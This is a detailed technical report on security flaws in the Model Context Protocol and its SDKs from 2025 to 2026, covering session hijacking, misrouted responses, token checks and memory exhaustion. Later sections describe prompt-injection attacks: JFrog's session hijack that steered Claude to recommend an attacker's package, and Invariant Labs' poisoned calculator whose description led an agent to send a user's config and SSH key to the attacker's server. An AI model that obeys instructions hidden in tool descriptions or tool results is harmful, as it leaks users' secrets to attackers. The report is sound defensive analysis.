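A login protects a server only if each later request comes from the person who logged in. Until July 2026, many remote MCP servers also gave each client a session ID, a value that linked its requests, and several flaws let outsiders or other users act inside somebody else's session. The maintainers removed sessions in the July 2026 revision, mainly to make servers easier to scale. This also ended session hijacking between programs that follow the new rules, but servers could still mix up their clients. In October the maintainers disclosed that the rewritten TypeScript SDK could send one client's response to another client, a flaw they had already fixed in the older SDK in February.

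### What a session ID did

A client started a session by sending an `initialize` request with its protocol version and capabilities, and the server replied with a session ID. The client put this ID in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header of every later request, and the server used it to find the data it kept about that client, such as unfinished jobs.

The session ID could also determine where answers went. In the older SSE transport, the client opened a stream and received a web address containing its session ID. It posted requests to that address, and the server answered through the stream. Only the ID linked the requests to the stream, so an attacker who knew it could post their own request and the server would send the answer to the victim. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) calls this prompt hijacking because the attacker can influence what the victim's AI model reads without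 touching the model or the victim's machine.

Attackers can guess a session ID or find one that has leaked. Belt's *MCP Phantom Task Injection* lists places where IDs leak, including malicious browser extensions and the logs of proxies and monitoring tools, which often record headers.

The main rule on session hijacking in the June 2025 best-practices guide is that servers MUST NOT use sessions for authentication. A server that requires a login therefore has to check the token on every request, and can't treat a known session ID as proof of identity. Belt also lists a requirement that servers bind session state to the client's identity, so that a stolen ID is useless to anyone else. Under the specification, session IDs SHOULD also be globally unique and cryptographically secure. Belt correctly notes that this is a SHOULD, though JFrog describes it as a requirement.

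Web developers had known about session hijacking long before MCP, and the guidance has no known link to a disclosed flaw.

### Predictable IDs in oatpp-mcp

oatpp-mcp adds MCP to Oat++, a framework for writing web applications in C++. It used the memory address of the object that held a session's data as the session ID. Programs reuse memory, so a new session could get the same address, and therefore the same ID, as one that had just ended.

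An attacker could open and close many sessions, record their IDs, and wait for the server to assign one of them to a real user. The attacker could then post requests under that ID. Most clients accept only responses with a number they expect, but they usually count up from a low number, so the attacker could send messages with many low numbers until one matched.

JFrog demonstrated the attack on a test server that recommends Python packages. When the user asked Claude to find a package for image processing, Claude presented the one the attacker had chosen instead of the real answer. A developer who installed that package could end up running the attacker's code.

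JFrog's advisory *JFSA-2025-001494691* (20 October 2025) rates the flaw (CVE-2025-6515) 6.8 out of 10 and offers no mitigation. The moderate score seems fair, since the attacker needs network access to the server and the flaw affects only servers that use the SSE transport. JFrog recommends random IDs with at least 128 bits of entropy, which makes them too hard to guess. It also recommends that sessions expire and that clients number their messages unpredictably.

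### Answers that reached the wrong client

A flaw in the official TypeScript SDK could leak data without an attacker. MCP messages use a format called JSON-RPC, in which each request has a number and the answer repeats it. The SDK's clients number their requests from 0, so two clients will normally use the same numbers. Suppose a company's server creates one transport object when it starts and uses it for everybody:

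1. Alice's client asks for her payslip in request 0. The transport notes that the answer to request 0 belongs on Alice's connection.
2. Before the payslip is ready, Bob's client sends its own request 0. The transport replaces Alice's connection with Bob's in its notes.
3. The server finishes Alice's request and sends her payslip to Bob.

GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), published on 4 February, describes this flaw as CVE-2026-25536. It affected every type of request in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3. The advisory also covers a related mistake, in which a developer creates a new transport for each client but connects them all to one server object. That object stores only the latest transport, so progress messages and a running tool's questions to the user can reach the wrong person. Some responses also go to the wrong connection, and the client that made the request times out.

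Both problems were most common on servers that ran without sessions. A server that created a new server object and transport for each session had neither problem. Sessions didn't cause this flaw, so removing them would not fix it.

Version 1.26.0 refuses to connect a server object that already has a connection. In stateless mode, it also refuses to reuse a transport for a second request. The update stops the leak, but an affected server then returns errors until its developer changes the code. These errors are inconvenient but safer than an opt-in fix, which can leave developers exposed without their knowing it. The link between the disclosure and these checks is documented.

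The flaw also affected packages built on the SDK. GitLab's 1 April advisory, *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), covers mcp-handler, which accepted the vulnerable SDK versions until its own version 1.1.0. According to GitLab, the data clients could end up sharing included tool results and their authentication context.

### Sessions and tasks without an owner

The Python SDK had two flaws in which it failed to check ownership. Version 1.27.2 fixed both, and they became public on 15 July 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) and *CVE-2026-52870* (2026).

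The first, CVE-2026-52869, affected servers that required a token. The SDK checked that each request had a valid token but looked up the session by its ID alone. A user with a valid token and somebody else's session ID could therefore send messages in that person's session. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), the answer went to the victim on the SSE transport but to the attacker on Streamable HTTP. The SDK generated random IDs, so the attacker first had to find one that had leaked.

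For each session, version 1.27.2 records the creator's OAuth client ID, along with the token's issuer and user if the server's token check supplies them. Anyone else who tries to use the session gets a 404 error, the same response as for a session that doesn't exist, so they can't learn whether the session ID is real.

Installing the fix doesn't fully protect every server. A hosted AI application may use one OAuth client for all its users. If the server's token check doesn't supply the user's identity, the SDK can't tell those users apart, and one could still enter another's session. Developers of such servers have to make the check supply it. Developers who replaced the SDK's built-in token check with their own also have to add an equivalent ownership check.

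CVE-2026-52870 concerned tasks, an experimental feature from the November 2025 revision that lets a client start a long job and collect the result later. The Python SDK did not record which session had created a task, and its `tasks/list` request returned every task on the server. Any connected client could therefore find other clients' tasks, read their results and cancel them.

An attacker could also collect questions that the server had queued for a task's owner. The server deleted each question on delivery, so the owner never saw the ones the attacker collected. The flaw was rated slightly more severe than the session flaw (7.6 against 7.1), which makes sense because the attacker didn't need a leaked ID. But the flaw affected only servers whose developers had turned tasks on.

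According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3481* (2026), the fix adds a marker to each task ID for the session that created it, and each session can now list and open only its own tasks. But if a developer chooses a task's ID or writes the task directly into storage, other clients can no longer list it but can still open it if they know the ID.

### A password prompt from a trusted server

Belt combined tasks with a stolen session ID and with elicitation, the feature that lets a server ask the user for information. The victim in this attack is connected to an honest server that has no login:

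1. The attacker sends the server one request with the victim's session ID, which starts a tool as a task.
2. The tool needs a password for another service, so the server sends a form to the session's stream, which is the victim's.
3. The victim sees a form from a server they trust and fills it in.
4. The attacker requests the task's result under the same session ID and receives the password.

Belt tested this on a small server written for the purpose, with a simulated user who approved everything. Anthropic closed the report as Informative because the server would have to break several existing rules. These rules forbid a server from asking for sensitive data in a form and require it to bind sessions to an identity and check who may access a task.

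Belt calls this position fair. But MCP allows servers without a login, and these have no identity to bind the session to. The rule about forms is more useful here, because a server that followed it would never have asked for the password in this way. Anthropic passed the report to the MCP maintainers and agreed that the specification should explain the authentication requirements for tasks and elicitation more clearly.

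Belt submitted the report through HackerOne, which MCP's repositories stopped using in February 2026, months before the Python fixes became public. There is no known link between the report and those fixes, and neither fix would have stopped the attack. The attacker acts in the victim's own session, so the task appears to belong to the right session, and the server has no tokens to compare.

### MCP without sessions

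The July 2026 revision removed the handshake (proposal SEP-2575) and the session header (SEP-2567). Each request now contains the protocol version and the client's capabilities in its `_meta` field. A service that runs on many machines can send a request to any of them, because the receiving machine doesn't need a record of earlier requests.

Some tools still have to keep data between calls. In the Model Context Protocol blog's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns a `basket_id`. The AI model then passes that ID as an ordinary argument when it calls the tool that adds an item. The server still stores the basket, but the protocol no longer handles the ID.

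The revision also changed how servers ask users for information. Previously, a server could send a question over an open stream. Now it responds to the client's request with the question and data called `requestState`, which records how far the work has got. The client gets the user's answer and repeats the original request, including the answer and the unchanged `requestState`. The revision also requires that a server ask only while it is processing a request from that client, which earlier revisions only recommended.

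Tasks moved out of the core protocol into an optional extension. The server now decides which calls become tasks, and clients check on a task by its ID. The maintainers removed `tasks/list` because, according to the blog, "it can't be scoped safely without sessions".

These changes affect the earlier flaws differently:

| Flaw | Under the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| Guessed session IDs (oatpp-mcp) | There is no session ID to guess |
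| Using another user's session (Python) | There is no session to enter |
| Reading other clients' tasks (Python) | Nobody can list tasks, but the server still has to check who may open one |
| A password prompt in the victim's session (Belt) | The question goes to whoever sent the request, here the attacker |
| Answers that reach the wrong client (TypeScript) | Still possible if the server's code shares objects between clients |

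### Scaling and security as motives

The maintainers mostly describe the removal of sessions as a way to run larger services. Under the old rules, every request from a client had to reach the machine that had issued its session ID, unless all the machines shared a store of sessions. The Model Context Protocol blog emphasizes that a server can now run behind an ordinary load balancer, which hands each request to the next machine. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* also stresses that servers are easier to deploy, scale and maintain.

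The dates also make it unlikely that the session flaws caused the redesign. The proposal to make MCP stateless dates from 18 June 2025, the same day as the guidance on session hijacking and before any of the disclosures above. The maintainers finalized the text of the release candidate on 21 May 2026, almost two months before the Python flaws became public. Private reports may have strengthened the case for removing sessions, but there is no known link between the removal and a disclosure.

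Security did influence some details. The maintainers gave a security reason for dropping `tasks/list`, although the problem arose only because they were removing sessions. They also justified the limit on questions by saying a user is "never prompted out of nowhere". Ending session hijacking seems to have been a welcome by-product of removing sessions.

Removing sessions also ended a storage problem, because a server that keeps no sessions can't run out of memory storing them. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* includes a flaw in the Python SDK in which sessions never expired and their number had no limit, so a client could fill the server's memory by opening more of them.

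These benefits apply only when both sides use the new revision. Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that all four of the best-supported SDKs had adopted it by the end of the first day. But many applications will continue to use older clients for some time. The TypeScript SDK's new function for web servers, `createMcpHandler`, also serves those clients, by default without sessions, according to Model Context Protocol documentation. Some servers still need sessions for features such as replaying missed messages. Cloudflare advises developers of these servers to keep the old code on a separate, temporary route and remove it once clients have moved to the new revision. Until then, the old session rules still matter on that route.

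### Akamai's criticism of the new design

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri analyzed the release candidate for Akamai, which sells protection for web services and MCP traffic. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarized their analysis on 25 June, a month before the final revision. They credit the revision with removing session hijacking and unexpected prompts from servers. They also credit it with strict OAuth 2.1 requirements, but this is overstated, because MCP logins had followed OAuth 2.1 since March 2025 and servers still don't have to require a login. Their main criticism is that developers now have to build protections that the protocol used to provide.

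The most serious risk they describe is that the client now holds the server's record of unfinished work. In an example from the Model Context Protocol blog, a tool asks the user to confirm the deletion of three files, and the server gives the client a `requestState` that looks like a random string. The string is text in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and it contains a step number and the names of the files. A malicious client could replace those names and send the string back with a confirmation. If the server had checked the client's permissions only before asking, it might delete someone else's files.

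A server can prevent this by signing the state. It uses a secret key to compute a code from the state, the user's identity and an expiry time, and sends the code along with the state. When the client returns them, the server recomputes the code and rejects the request if the two codes differ. Every machine that might receive the request needs the same key, but sharing a key is much simpler than sharing a store of sessions. According to Zavodchik and colleagues, the specification includes a warning to verify the state's integrity but no standard way to do it. Developers may therefore invent weak methods or skip the check.

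An attacker can guess IDs such as `basket_id` if they are predictable, as with the session IDs in oatpp-mcp. A `basket_id` also passes through the model's context, where text from another server might cause the model to reveal it. Session IDs travelled in a header, which didn't need to be in that context. A server that checks on every call whether the user owns the basket is safe even if an attacker guesses or obtains the ID.

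Akamai also warns about requests whose headers and bodies disagree. The revision requires clients to repeat the method and the tool's name in two headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, so that a gateway can route a request without reading the whole message. Suppose a company's gateway blocks a tool called `delete_file` by checking the `Mcp-Name` header. An attacker could write `search` in the header and `delete_file` in the body. The gateway would let the request through, and a server that didn't compare the header with the body would delete the file.

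The specification guards against this by requiring servers to reject a request if its headers and body disagree, and the revision defines an error code for such rejections. Akamai's analysis doesn't mention this rule, so it overstates the risk for servers that follow it. But the gateway can't verify that the server behind it enforces the rule, so a company that relies on header checks should test the server by sending it a mismatched request.

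Developers can also have clients copy selected tool arguments into headers. If one of those arguments is a password or an access key, it will appear in proxy logs, much as session IDs did.

Some of the other risks on Akamai's list are less new. A client could add `"authenticated": true` to the `_meta` field, and a server that trusted it would grant access to anyone. But a server should never trust a client's claims about its own rights, under any revision. Attackers could also start resource-intensive background tasks and disconnect, leaving the server to finish them. Developers therefore need to limit tasks, though they have somewhat more control than before because the server now decides what becomes a task. Servers can also now supply small interactive pages for the AI application to display. The application has to isolate these pages from the rest of its interface, but a malicious script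 in one could still show a fake form or steal the data on that page.

Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, agrees that enforcement has moved from the protocol to developers. This is partly true, but the old protocol enforced less than this implies. Servers already had to bind sessions to their users, and the Python SDK didn't do so until version 1.27.2.

### The same mix-up in the new TypeScript SDK

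Version 2 of the TypeScript SDK splits the library into separate packages for servers and clients. *MCP-SDK* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, describes five advisories that the maintainers published for the SDK on 20 October 2026. One of them, CVE-2026-111770, is a recurrence of the February flaw. In versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the server package, two clients that shared a transport or server object could each send a request numbered 0, and one could receive the other's answer.

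Developers could easily make this mistake by following the official instructions. The maintainers provide small packages that connect the SDK to Hono, Express, Fastify and Node, four common ways to build web servers in JavaScript. The README examples for these packages created the shared object once, when the server started, instead of for each request. KIberblick warns that anyone who followed the examples has probably copied the flaw. However, the SDK's guide to `createMcpHandler` described a safe method that handles each request separately.

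The older 1.x versions had been safe since 1.26.0, so the rewritten packages evidently lacked the checks that the maintainers had added in February. The July revision may have made the omission more harmful, because the February advisory had described the problem as most common on servers without sessions, and the revision made every server work without them.

Version 2.3.0 restores the checks against sharing. A second attempt to connect the same server object fails with the error `ALREADY_CONNECTED`, and a stateless transport rejects its second request. After the update, an affected server doesn't work properly until its developer uses `createMcpHandler`, creates a new server object and transport for each request, or, if the server still supports sessions, creates one pair for each session. Any of these changes also fixes the flaw in versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0, so developers can make them before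 updating. The maintainers have also corrected the README examples. The link between the advisory and the new checks is documented, and no rule in the specification needed changing.

CVE-2026-111767, published on the same day, concerned the experimental tasks of the November 2025 revision. Like the Python SDK, the TypeScript SDK didn't tie a task to the session that created it. The flaw affected only servers that used the `taskStore` option in versions 1.24.0 to 1.31.0. Version 1.32.0 fixes it, and developers don't need to change their code.

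The TypeScript advisory came more than three months after the Python one, although joint releases of such fixes are a goal of the July security policy. The Python flaw may have been reported before that policy took effect, but the Python advisory, published on 15 July, described the mistake in enough detail for anyone to look for it in the TypeScript code.

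## September to November 2026: rules that the SDKs and servers did not enforce

The TypeScript SDK's October advisories also concerned one of MCP's older login rules. Since June 2025, servers have had to check the audience of every access token and reject tokens meant for another service. The SDK had no such check until October 2026, and the check is still off by default. Two academic studies in 2026 found many more rules that servers or SDKs did not enforce. The maintainers' main remedy is a suite of automated tests, but it would probably have missed most of these flaws.

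### The missing audience check

In a server built with the TypeScript SDK, the SDK's `requireBearerAuth()` takes the token from each request and passes it to `verifyAccessToken()`, which the developer writes to check whether the token is genuine. The SDK never compared the token's audience with the server's address, so a token issued for another service could give access to the MCP server unless the developer had added that check.

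Some developers knew about this. *Atlas survey* (2026), a set of notes from June, tells readers to check the audience themselves because "the middleware won't do audience binding for you". Four months later, the problem got the identifier CVE-2026-111771. According to KIberblick, it has medium severity and affects versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 of the older package and 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the new server package.

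The fixed versions, 1.32.0 and 2.3.0, came out on 2 October, as Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records. Developers therefore had 18 days to update before the advisory appeared. But the release notes present the check as a new option, and it does nothing until a developer makes two changes:

1. Pass the server's identifier, usually its web address, to `requireBearerAuth()` as `expectedResource`.
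2. Make `verifyAccessToken()` return the token's audience as `AuthInfo.resource`.

The SDK then compares the two values and returns a 401 error if they don't match. A developer who makes only the first change will notice quickly because the server rejects every request, but one who makes only the second gets no protection and no error. Developers who can't update yet can make `verifyAccessToken()` reject any token whose audience doesn't include their server.

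The maintainers probably left the check off because turning it on would have locked users out of working servers. Token formats depend on the login service, so the SDK relies on the developer's function to read the token. Many existing functions presumably don't report an audience, so after a routine update their servers would have rejected everyone, even if the function already checked the audience itself. The SDK also can't always determine its server's public address, which may belong to a proxy in front of it. Some login services ignore the `resource` parameter and put a different value in the token.

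These are good reasons for caution with the older package, but they are weaker for version 2, which already required developers to change their code. The maintainers could have made `expectedResource` mandatory there, with an explicit way to opt out.

An audience check also fails if several services share one audience. GCVE's *GHSA-5H2M-4Q8J-PQPJ* (2026) describes how FastMCP's OAuth proxy ignored the address the client had named and issued tokens for a base address from its own settings, so a token for one server could work at another. The MCP project's own registry, where developers publish their servers, had a similar flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44428*, every deployment of the registry software accepted the same fixed audience, so a token from one deployment also worked at the others. Version 1.7.6 of the registry software fixed this.

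### Requests that exhaust memory

CVE-2026-111768, a high-severity flaw, lets an attacker crash a TypeScript server with a single request, without logging in. The SDK checks each tool call's arguments against the tool's schema, but it didn't limit how many list elements and object keys it would check. By default, a request can be up to 4 MiB, enough for a list of about two million single-digit numbers. KIberblick reports that one request within this limit could use up the process's memory, and that tools that accept lists are most at risk.

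The fixed versions have a `maxToolInputElements` option that is also off by default. KIberblick recommends setting it just above the largest input a server's tools need and lowering the request size limit.

Other official SDKs had comparable flaws that year, and the TypeScript SDK had one in January. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0621* (2026) explains that the SDK converted some address templates into search patterns with one repetition nested inside another. A crafted address could make the program try an enormous number of ways to match it against the pattern, which kept the processor fully occupied.

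The later flaws came from reading data without a limit. The Ruby SDK read a request of any size into memory before it checked the session, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-67432*. In a test, one 512 MB request increased a server process's memory from 44 MB to 1.66 GB. That growth was about three times the size of the request. SecureLayer7 reports 37-fold amplification because it compares the process with its idle size. OSV's *CVE-2026-67432* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and gives 0.23.0 as the fixed version.

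OSV's *CVE-2026-53965* (2026) describes how the PHP SDK's client stored an incoming stream without a limit, so a malicious server could exhaust the client's memory. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53937* (2026), the Kotlin SDK had the same weakness on the stdio transport, because it collected text until the end of a line and the other side could send a line that never ended. This advisory appeared on 8 September, but its CVE number dates from 11 June, before the July security policy. That policy excludes reports in which one side of a stdio connection can do no more than overload the other, so a similar report might not lead to an advisory today.

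The July 2026 revision did set limits on one kind of overload. Tools can now describe their inputs with the full JSON Schema language, including conditions and references to other schemas. A malicious server could presumably use these features to write a schema that takes a client a very long time to process. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, implementations should therefore limit the depth of schemas and the time spent on validation. They also must not automatically fetch schemas from external addresses, because doing so could lead to server-side request forgery.

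These limits came with the richer schemas in proposal SEP-2106 and have no known link to a disclosure. They probably would not have prevented the October flaw. In that case, the developer supplied the schema and the attacker supplied too much data, so a server might run out of memory before it reached a time limit.

### Headers sent to another site

The fifth October advisory, CVE-2026-111769, concerned the TypeScript SDK's client. A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the client to a different address. The SDK followed redirects to other sites and sent its custom headers there, including any access key in a header such as `X-API-Key`. Two redirect codes, 307 and 308, also make a client resend the request body. During a login, that body can contain the client's secret and a refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens.

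Updating is enough to fix this. The updated client follows a redirect only within the same origin, or from `http` to `https` on the same host. KIberblick advises replacing any keys that may have reached another site.

In this case the maintainers accepted that the update would break some programs. If a server legitimately redirects clients to another host, the client now fails until its developer enters the final address or sets `redirectPolicy: 'follow'`.

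### Why some fixes need a setting

Several fixes from 2025 and 2026 protect everyone who updates, while others require a further step. Whether a fix needs that step often depends on what the SDK can determine automatically.

| Flaw | What the SDK needs to know | Result of updating |
|---|---|---|
| Headers sent to another site (TypeScript) | Whether two addresses have the same origin | Protected |
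| Responses sent to the wrong client (TypeScript) | Whether an object is already in use | Protected, but affected servers return errors until their code changes |
| DNS rebinding (TypeScript and Python) | Which host names are legitimate | Protected only on localhost with the standard set-up |
| Credentials sent to a false login service (Python) | Which service issued the credentials | Two login components also need `issuer=` |
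| Tokens for another service (TypeScript) | The server's identifier and the token's audience | No protection until the developer sets it up |
| Oversized input (TypeScript) | The largest legitimate input | No protection until the developer sets a limit |

The maintainers mostly turn a protection on when the SDK has the necessary information and leave it to the developer otherwise. The policy is sensible, but it doesn't fully explain the last row. The SDK can't determine the largest input a tool needs, but very few tools need two million elements, so a generous default limit would have stopped the worst requests with little downside.

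Opt-in fixes also create a problem for companies that track flaws automatically. A scanner typically compares the installed version of a package with the versions listed in an advisory, so it stops warning once a developer updates, even if nobody has turned the protection on. An SDK could reduce this risk by printing a warning whenever a server starts with login enabled but no expected audience set.

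### Logins on 119 real servers

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 addresses from Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA. They sent each one an MCP handshake and found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without a login, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

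A missing login isn't always a mistake, since MCP makes authorization optional. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer system, where anyone could look up more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, reports a higher figure for December: 53% of 8,774 remote servers lacked authentication. That figure comes from AllMCPs telemetry, whereas Zhou and colleagues scanned the internet. The two samples may contain quite different servers, so the higher figure doesn't show that the share has risen since May.

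For detailed tests, the researchers needed servers where they could register a client automatically. They found 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, then removed duplicates, servers that didn't work, and 316 behind strict company access controls, which left 119. They logged in to each with Visual Studio Code's Copilot, recorded the traffic, and sent altered requests to see what the server would accept. Their program flagged 379 possible flaws, and they confirmed 325 by hand, including at least one in every server.

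| Flaw | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| The login works without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show the redirect address | 72 |
| The login accepts a redirect address the client didn't register | 28 |
| The login accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| The second login, to the service behind the server, lacks PKCE | 12 |
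| An attacker can change a redirect address inside the `state` value | 7 |
| An authorization code works more than once | 6 |
| The `state` value is missing or predictable | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, so they don't quite agree with the total of 325.

The finding that every server had a flaw depends heavily on the first row. Open registration is meant to accept clients unknown to the server, and the researchers tested only servers that offered it. An arbitrary redirect address is most dangerous when the consent page doesn't show it to the user, which was the case on 72 servers. However, seven of the study's nine CVE numbers are for open registration, so the researchers weren't alone in treating it as a vulnerability.

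The study also overstates what PKCE would have achieved in one of its examples. A document service accepted an attacker's redirect address and a login without PKCE, which allowed an account takeover. But PKCE can't stop an attacker who starts the login, as this one did, so the flaw that mattered was that the service accepted the attacker's redirect address.

The seven servers with a changeable `state` value had the same flaw that Obsidian Security found in an unnamed company's proxy in 2025. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the address on the server and using a random string as the `state` value.

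They attribute many of the flaws to rules that changed faster than servers did. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) raises the same concern about older servers. This plausibly explains some flaws, but probably not missing PKCE, which MCP has required clients to use since its first authorization rules in March 2025.

Several vendors acknowledged the reports. The researchers also asked MCP's maintainers to require PKCE enforcement and limits on redirect addresses. Two months after the study, the July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration, but there is no known link between the two. The results may not apply to MCP servers in general, since the search engines can't find servers on private networks and the tests excluded every server without dynamic registration.

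### Comparing the SDKs with the specification

*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript SDK against the November 2025 revision of the specification. The rules appear in two forms, and the paper used a different method for each.

Some rules are in a machine-readable schema. For example, a server that requests a response from a model can rate the importance of cost with a number between 0 and 1. The researchers' program searched the Python SDK's code for this limit and didn't find it. It then confirmed the gap by submitting 1001, which the SDK accepted.

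Other rules are written in ordinary sentences, such as the rule that a server must not ask the user a question in a mode the client doesn't support. For these, the program selected the relevant functions from the SDK and asked an AI model, GPT-5.5, three times whether they omitted the required check. A review of the surrounding code and, where possible, a test confirmed only 5 of the 39 suspected violations of these rules, compared with 27 of 44 for the schema rules.

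Sun and colleagues found 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, which the maintainers reproduced and confirmed. They are withholding the details until the maintainers fix the gaps, but they describe one, found only in TypeScript, as a mandatory authorization constraint that the SDK doesn't enforce. The missing audience check would fit that description, but nothing public connects the two.

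Most of the gaps are less serious. In 21 of the 32, the SDK accepts badly formed text, usually where the specification requires a web address. This does harm only if a program later opens or displays the address. Attacks on mcp-remote and other clients had shown that this can happen, but many developers add their own checks.

The researchers tested this on 32 public servers run by companies such as Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted malformed addresses in the handshake, where a client describes itself. But when the researchers requested a resource at a malformed address, 15 of the 21 servers that supported resource requests rejected it. Five looked for the resource and didn't find it, and one accepted the request.

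MCPGuard found relevant code for only about 70% of the 485 rules written as sentences, so it did not check the rest. It also can't detect a flaw, such as unlimited memory use, if no rule in the specification forbids it.

### One request-forgery flaw in five organizations

Some flaws are in the tools that server developers write, over which the SDK and the protocol have little control. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes five cases of server-side request forgery that the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found. In each, a tool took all or part of an address from an AI agent and sent a request without checking the destination. Anyone who could influence the agent could therefore make the server contact internal systems.

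Versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had the flaw. The advisory for CVE-2026-14540 rates it 8.0 out of 10 and credits Mohiuddin. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, and only one of them restricted fetches to a list of permitted sites. The other three fixes came from the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin says that five servers run by US federal agencies have unresolved problems.

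Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would make this mistake, and takes the five cases as confirmation that the problem is structural. The cases show that the mistake is easy to make, but web developers made it long before MCP, and one researcher went looking for these examples, so they don't show that it is more common in MCP servers than in other software. MCP adds the danger that the address may come from a model that has processed an attacker's text.

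Mohiuddin also proposed rules in June, in a document submitted to the IETF. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) would require servers to check the IP address when they connect, which guards against DNS rebinding. It also recommends that servers not follow redirects by default. These rules are sound, but the draft is wrong to justify them by claiming that MCP's specification has no binding security requirements, since the audience rule is one.

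The specification has little guidance on this flaw, though. Its page on tools states that servers MUST validate all tool inputs, but doesn't explain how to validate an address. The best-practices guide has detailed advice on request forgery, but that advice is for clients that look up a login service. The draft is one person's proposal, which the IETF has not endorsed, and it expired on 3 December 2026. One of its rules was out of date by then, because it refers to the handshake that MCP removed in July.

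### A test for every new rule

The MCP project has a conformance suite, a set of automated tests that act as a client or server and check how the other side behaves. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a proposal to change the standard can no longer become final until the suite contains a matching test. The proposal SEP-2484 sets out this requirement. The project also uses the suite to score its official SDKs, which it groups into tiers. Top-tier SDKs were expected to support the July 2026 revision within the ten weeks before its release.

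The tests for the issuer rule show how this works. The project keeps a list of each proposal's requirements and records whether a test covers them. In May, the list for SEP-2468 had four requirements without a test. pcarleton (2026), in *feat(sep-2468): cover the remaining untested traceability rows*, wrote tests for two of them:

- The first test offers the client a metadata document that names a false issuer. The addresses in the document appear nowhere else, so a client that contacts them must have trusted the document.
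- The second sends the correct issuer with an extra slash at the end. A client passes only if it rejects the login.

To make sure the second test was useful, pcarleton wrote a client that wrongly ignores the slash. The client passed all 14 checks in the older issuer test and failed the new one.

The other two requirements concern login services, and pcarleton marked them as excluded. Testing them means completing a login, but at that time the suite could only read a login service's metadata.

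### What the tests would have caught

Sun and colleagues ran the official suite on the same SDK versions as MCPGuard. Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks, and the suite exposed none of the 32 gaps. It mostly sends valid messages to a running example server, while these gaps appear only when a message breaks a rule. A test client built with an official SDK may reject such a message before sending it, so Sun and colleagues wrote raw messages instead.

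The suite could test the audience rule by sending a server a valid token issued for another service. But the rule dates from June 2025, and SEP-2484 requires tests only for new proposals. A passing result could also be misleading, because the check is now optional. The SDK's example server would pass if its developers had turned the check on, but other servers built with the same SDK would still accept the wrong tokens if their developers had left it off.

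Memory exhaustion is harder to test for, because the tests check written rules and no rule sets a maximum number of elements. In May, the project's list of requirements for SEP-2106, which introduced the new schema limits, showed one as tested and four as excluded. A test for responses that reach the wrong client would need two clients that send requests with the same number at the same time. A test for the request-forgery flaws would need information about which of a server's tools fetch addresses and what those tools are allowed to reach.

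Of these flaws, the suite was most likely to catch the Python SDK's credential flaw. The test with the false metadata document, ready on 22 May 2026, imitates one form of the attack that Cycode later demonstrated, but the SDK remained vulnerable until September. It is unclear whether its maintainers ran the test before then or what they did with the result.

For now, the suite is least able to detect the flaws in the servers that Zhou and colleagues studied. Most of those flaws were in login services, and a test that reads only a service's metadata can't show whether the service accepts a login without PKCE or sends a code to an address the client never registered.

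## April 2025 to December 2026: malicious tool descriptions and prompt injection

A conformance test can check whether a server rejects the wrong token, but not whether a tool's description is truthful. An attacker can change what the AI model does by hiding instructions in a description or in the results a tool returns. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this in April 2025 with a calculator that stole login keys. More than a year and a half later, MCP still did not require clients to detect changed descriptions, and the maintainers had not accepted any proposal to sign or version tool definitions.

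### A calculator that copies private files

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, describes an attack that uses a calculator tool called `add`, which takes two numbers and a third argument, `sidenote`. The tool's description instructs the model to read two files on the user's machine, copy their contents into `sidenote`, and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. One file contains the settings for the user's MCP servers, often including access keys. The other is a private key for logging in to remote machines. When the researchers connected the tool to Cursor, its agent read both files and sent them to the tool's malicious server.

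Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed only a short name for the tool. Even the expanded view left out the stolen key, so the call appeared only to add numbers.

Three weeks later, Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) pointed out that a poisoned tool can do harm even if nobody uses it, because the model reads the tool's description before any call. A description could instruct the model to put subtle security flaws in the code it writes, or to play down security alerts. Asking the user to approve each call to the malicious tool doesn't prevent this.

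The attacker doesn't need to run a server either, because a legitimate server can return malicious text, as with the GitHub issue and the Slack message in earlier attacks. A March 2026 post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes another case, in which the user has connected a calendar server and a tool that runs code on their machine. An attacker hides instructions in the description of a calendar event. The model reads the event and uses the code-running tool to carry out the instructions.

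### One hostile server and one honest one

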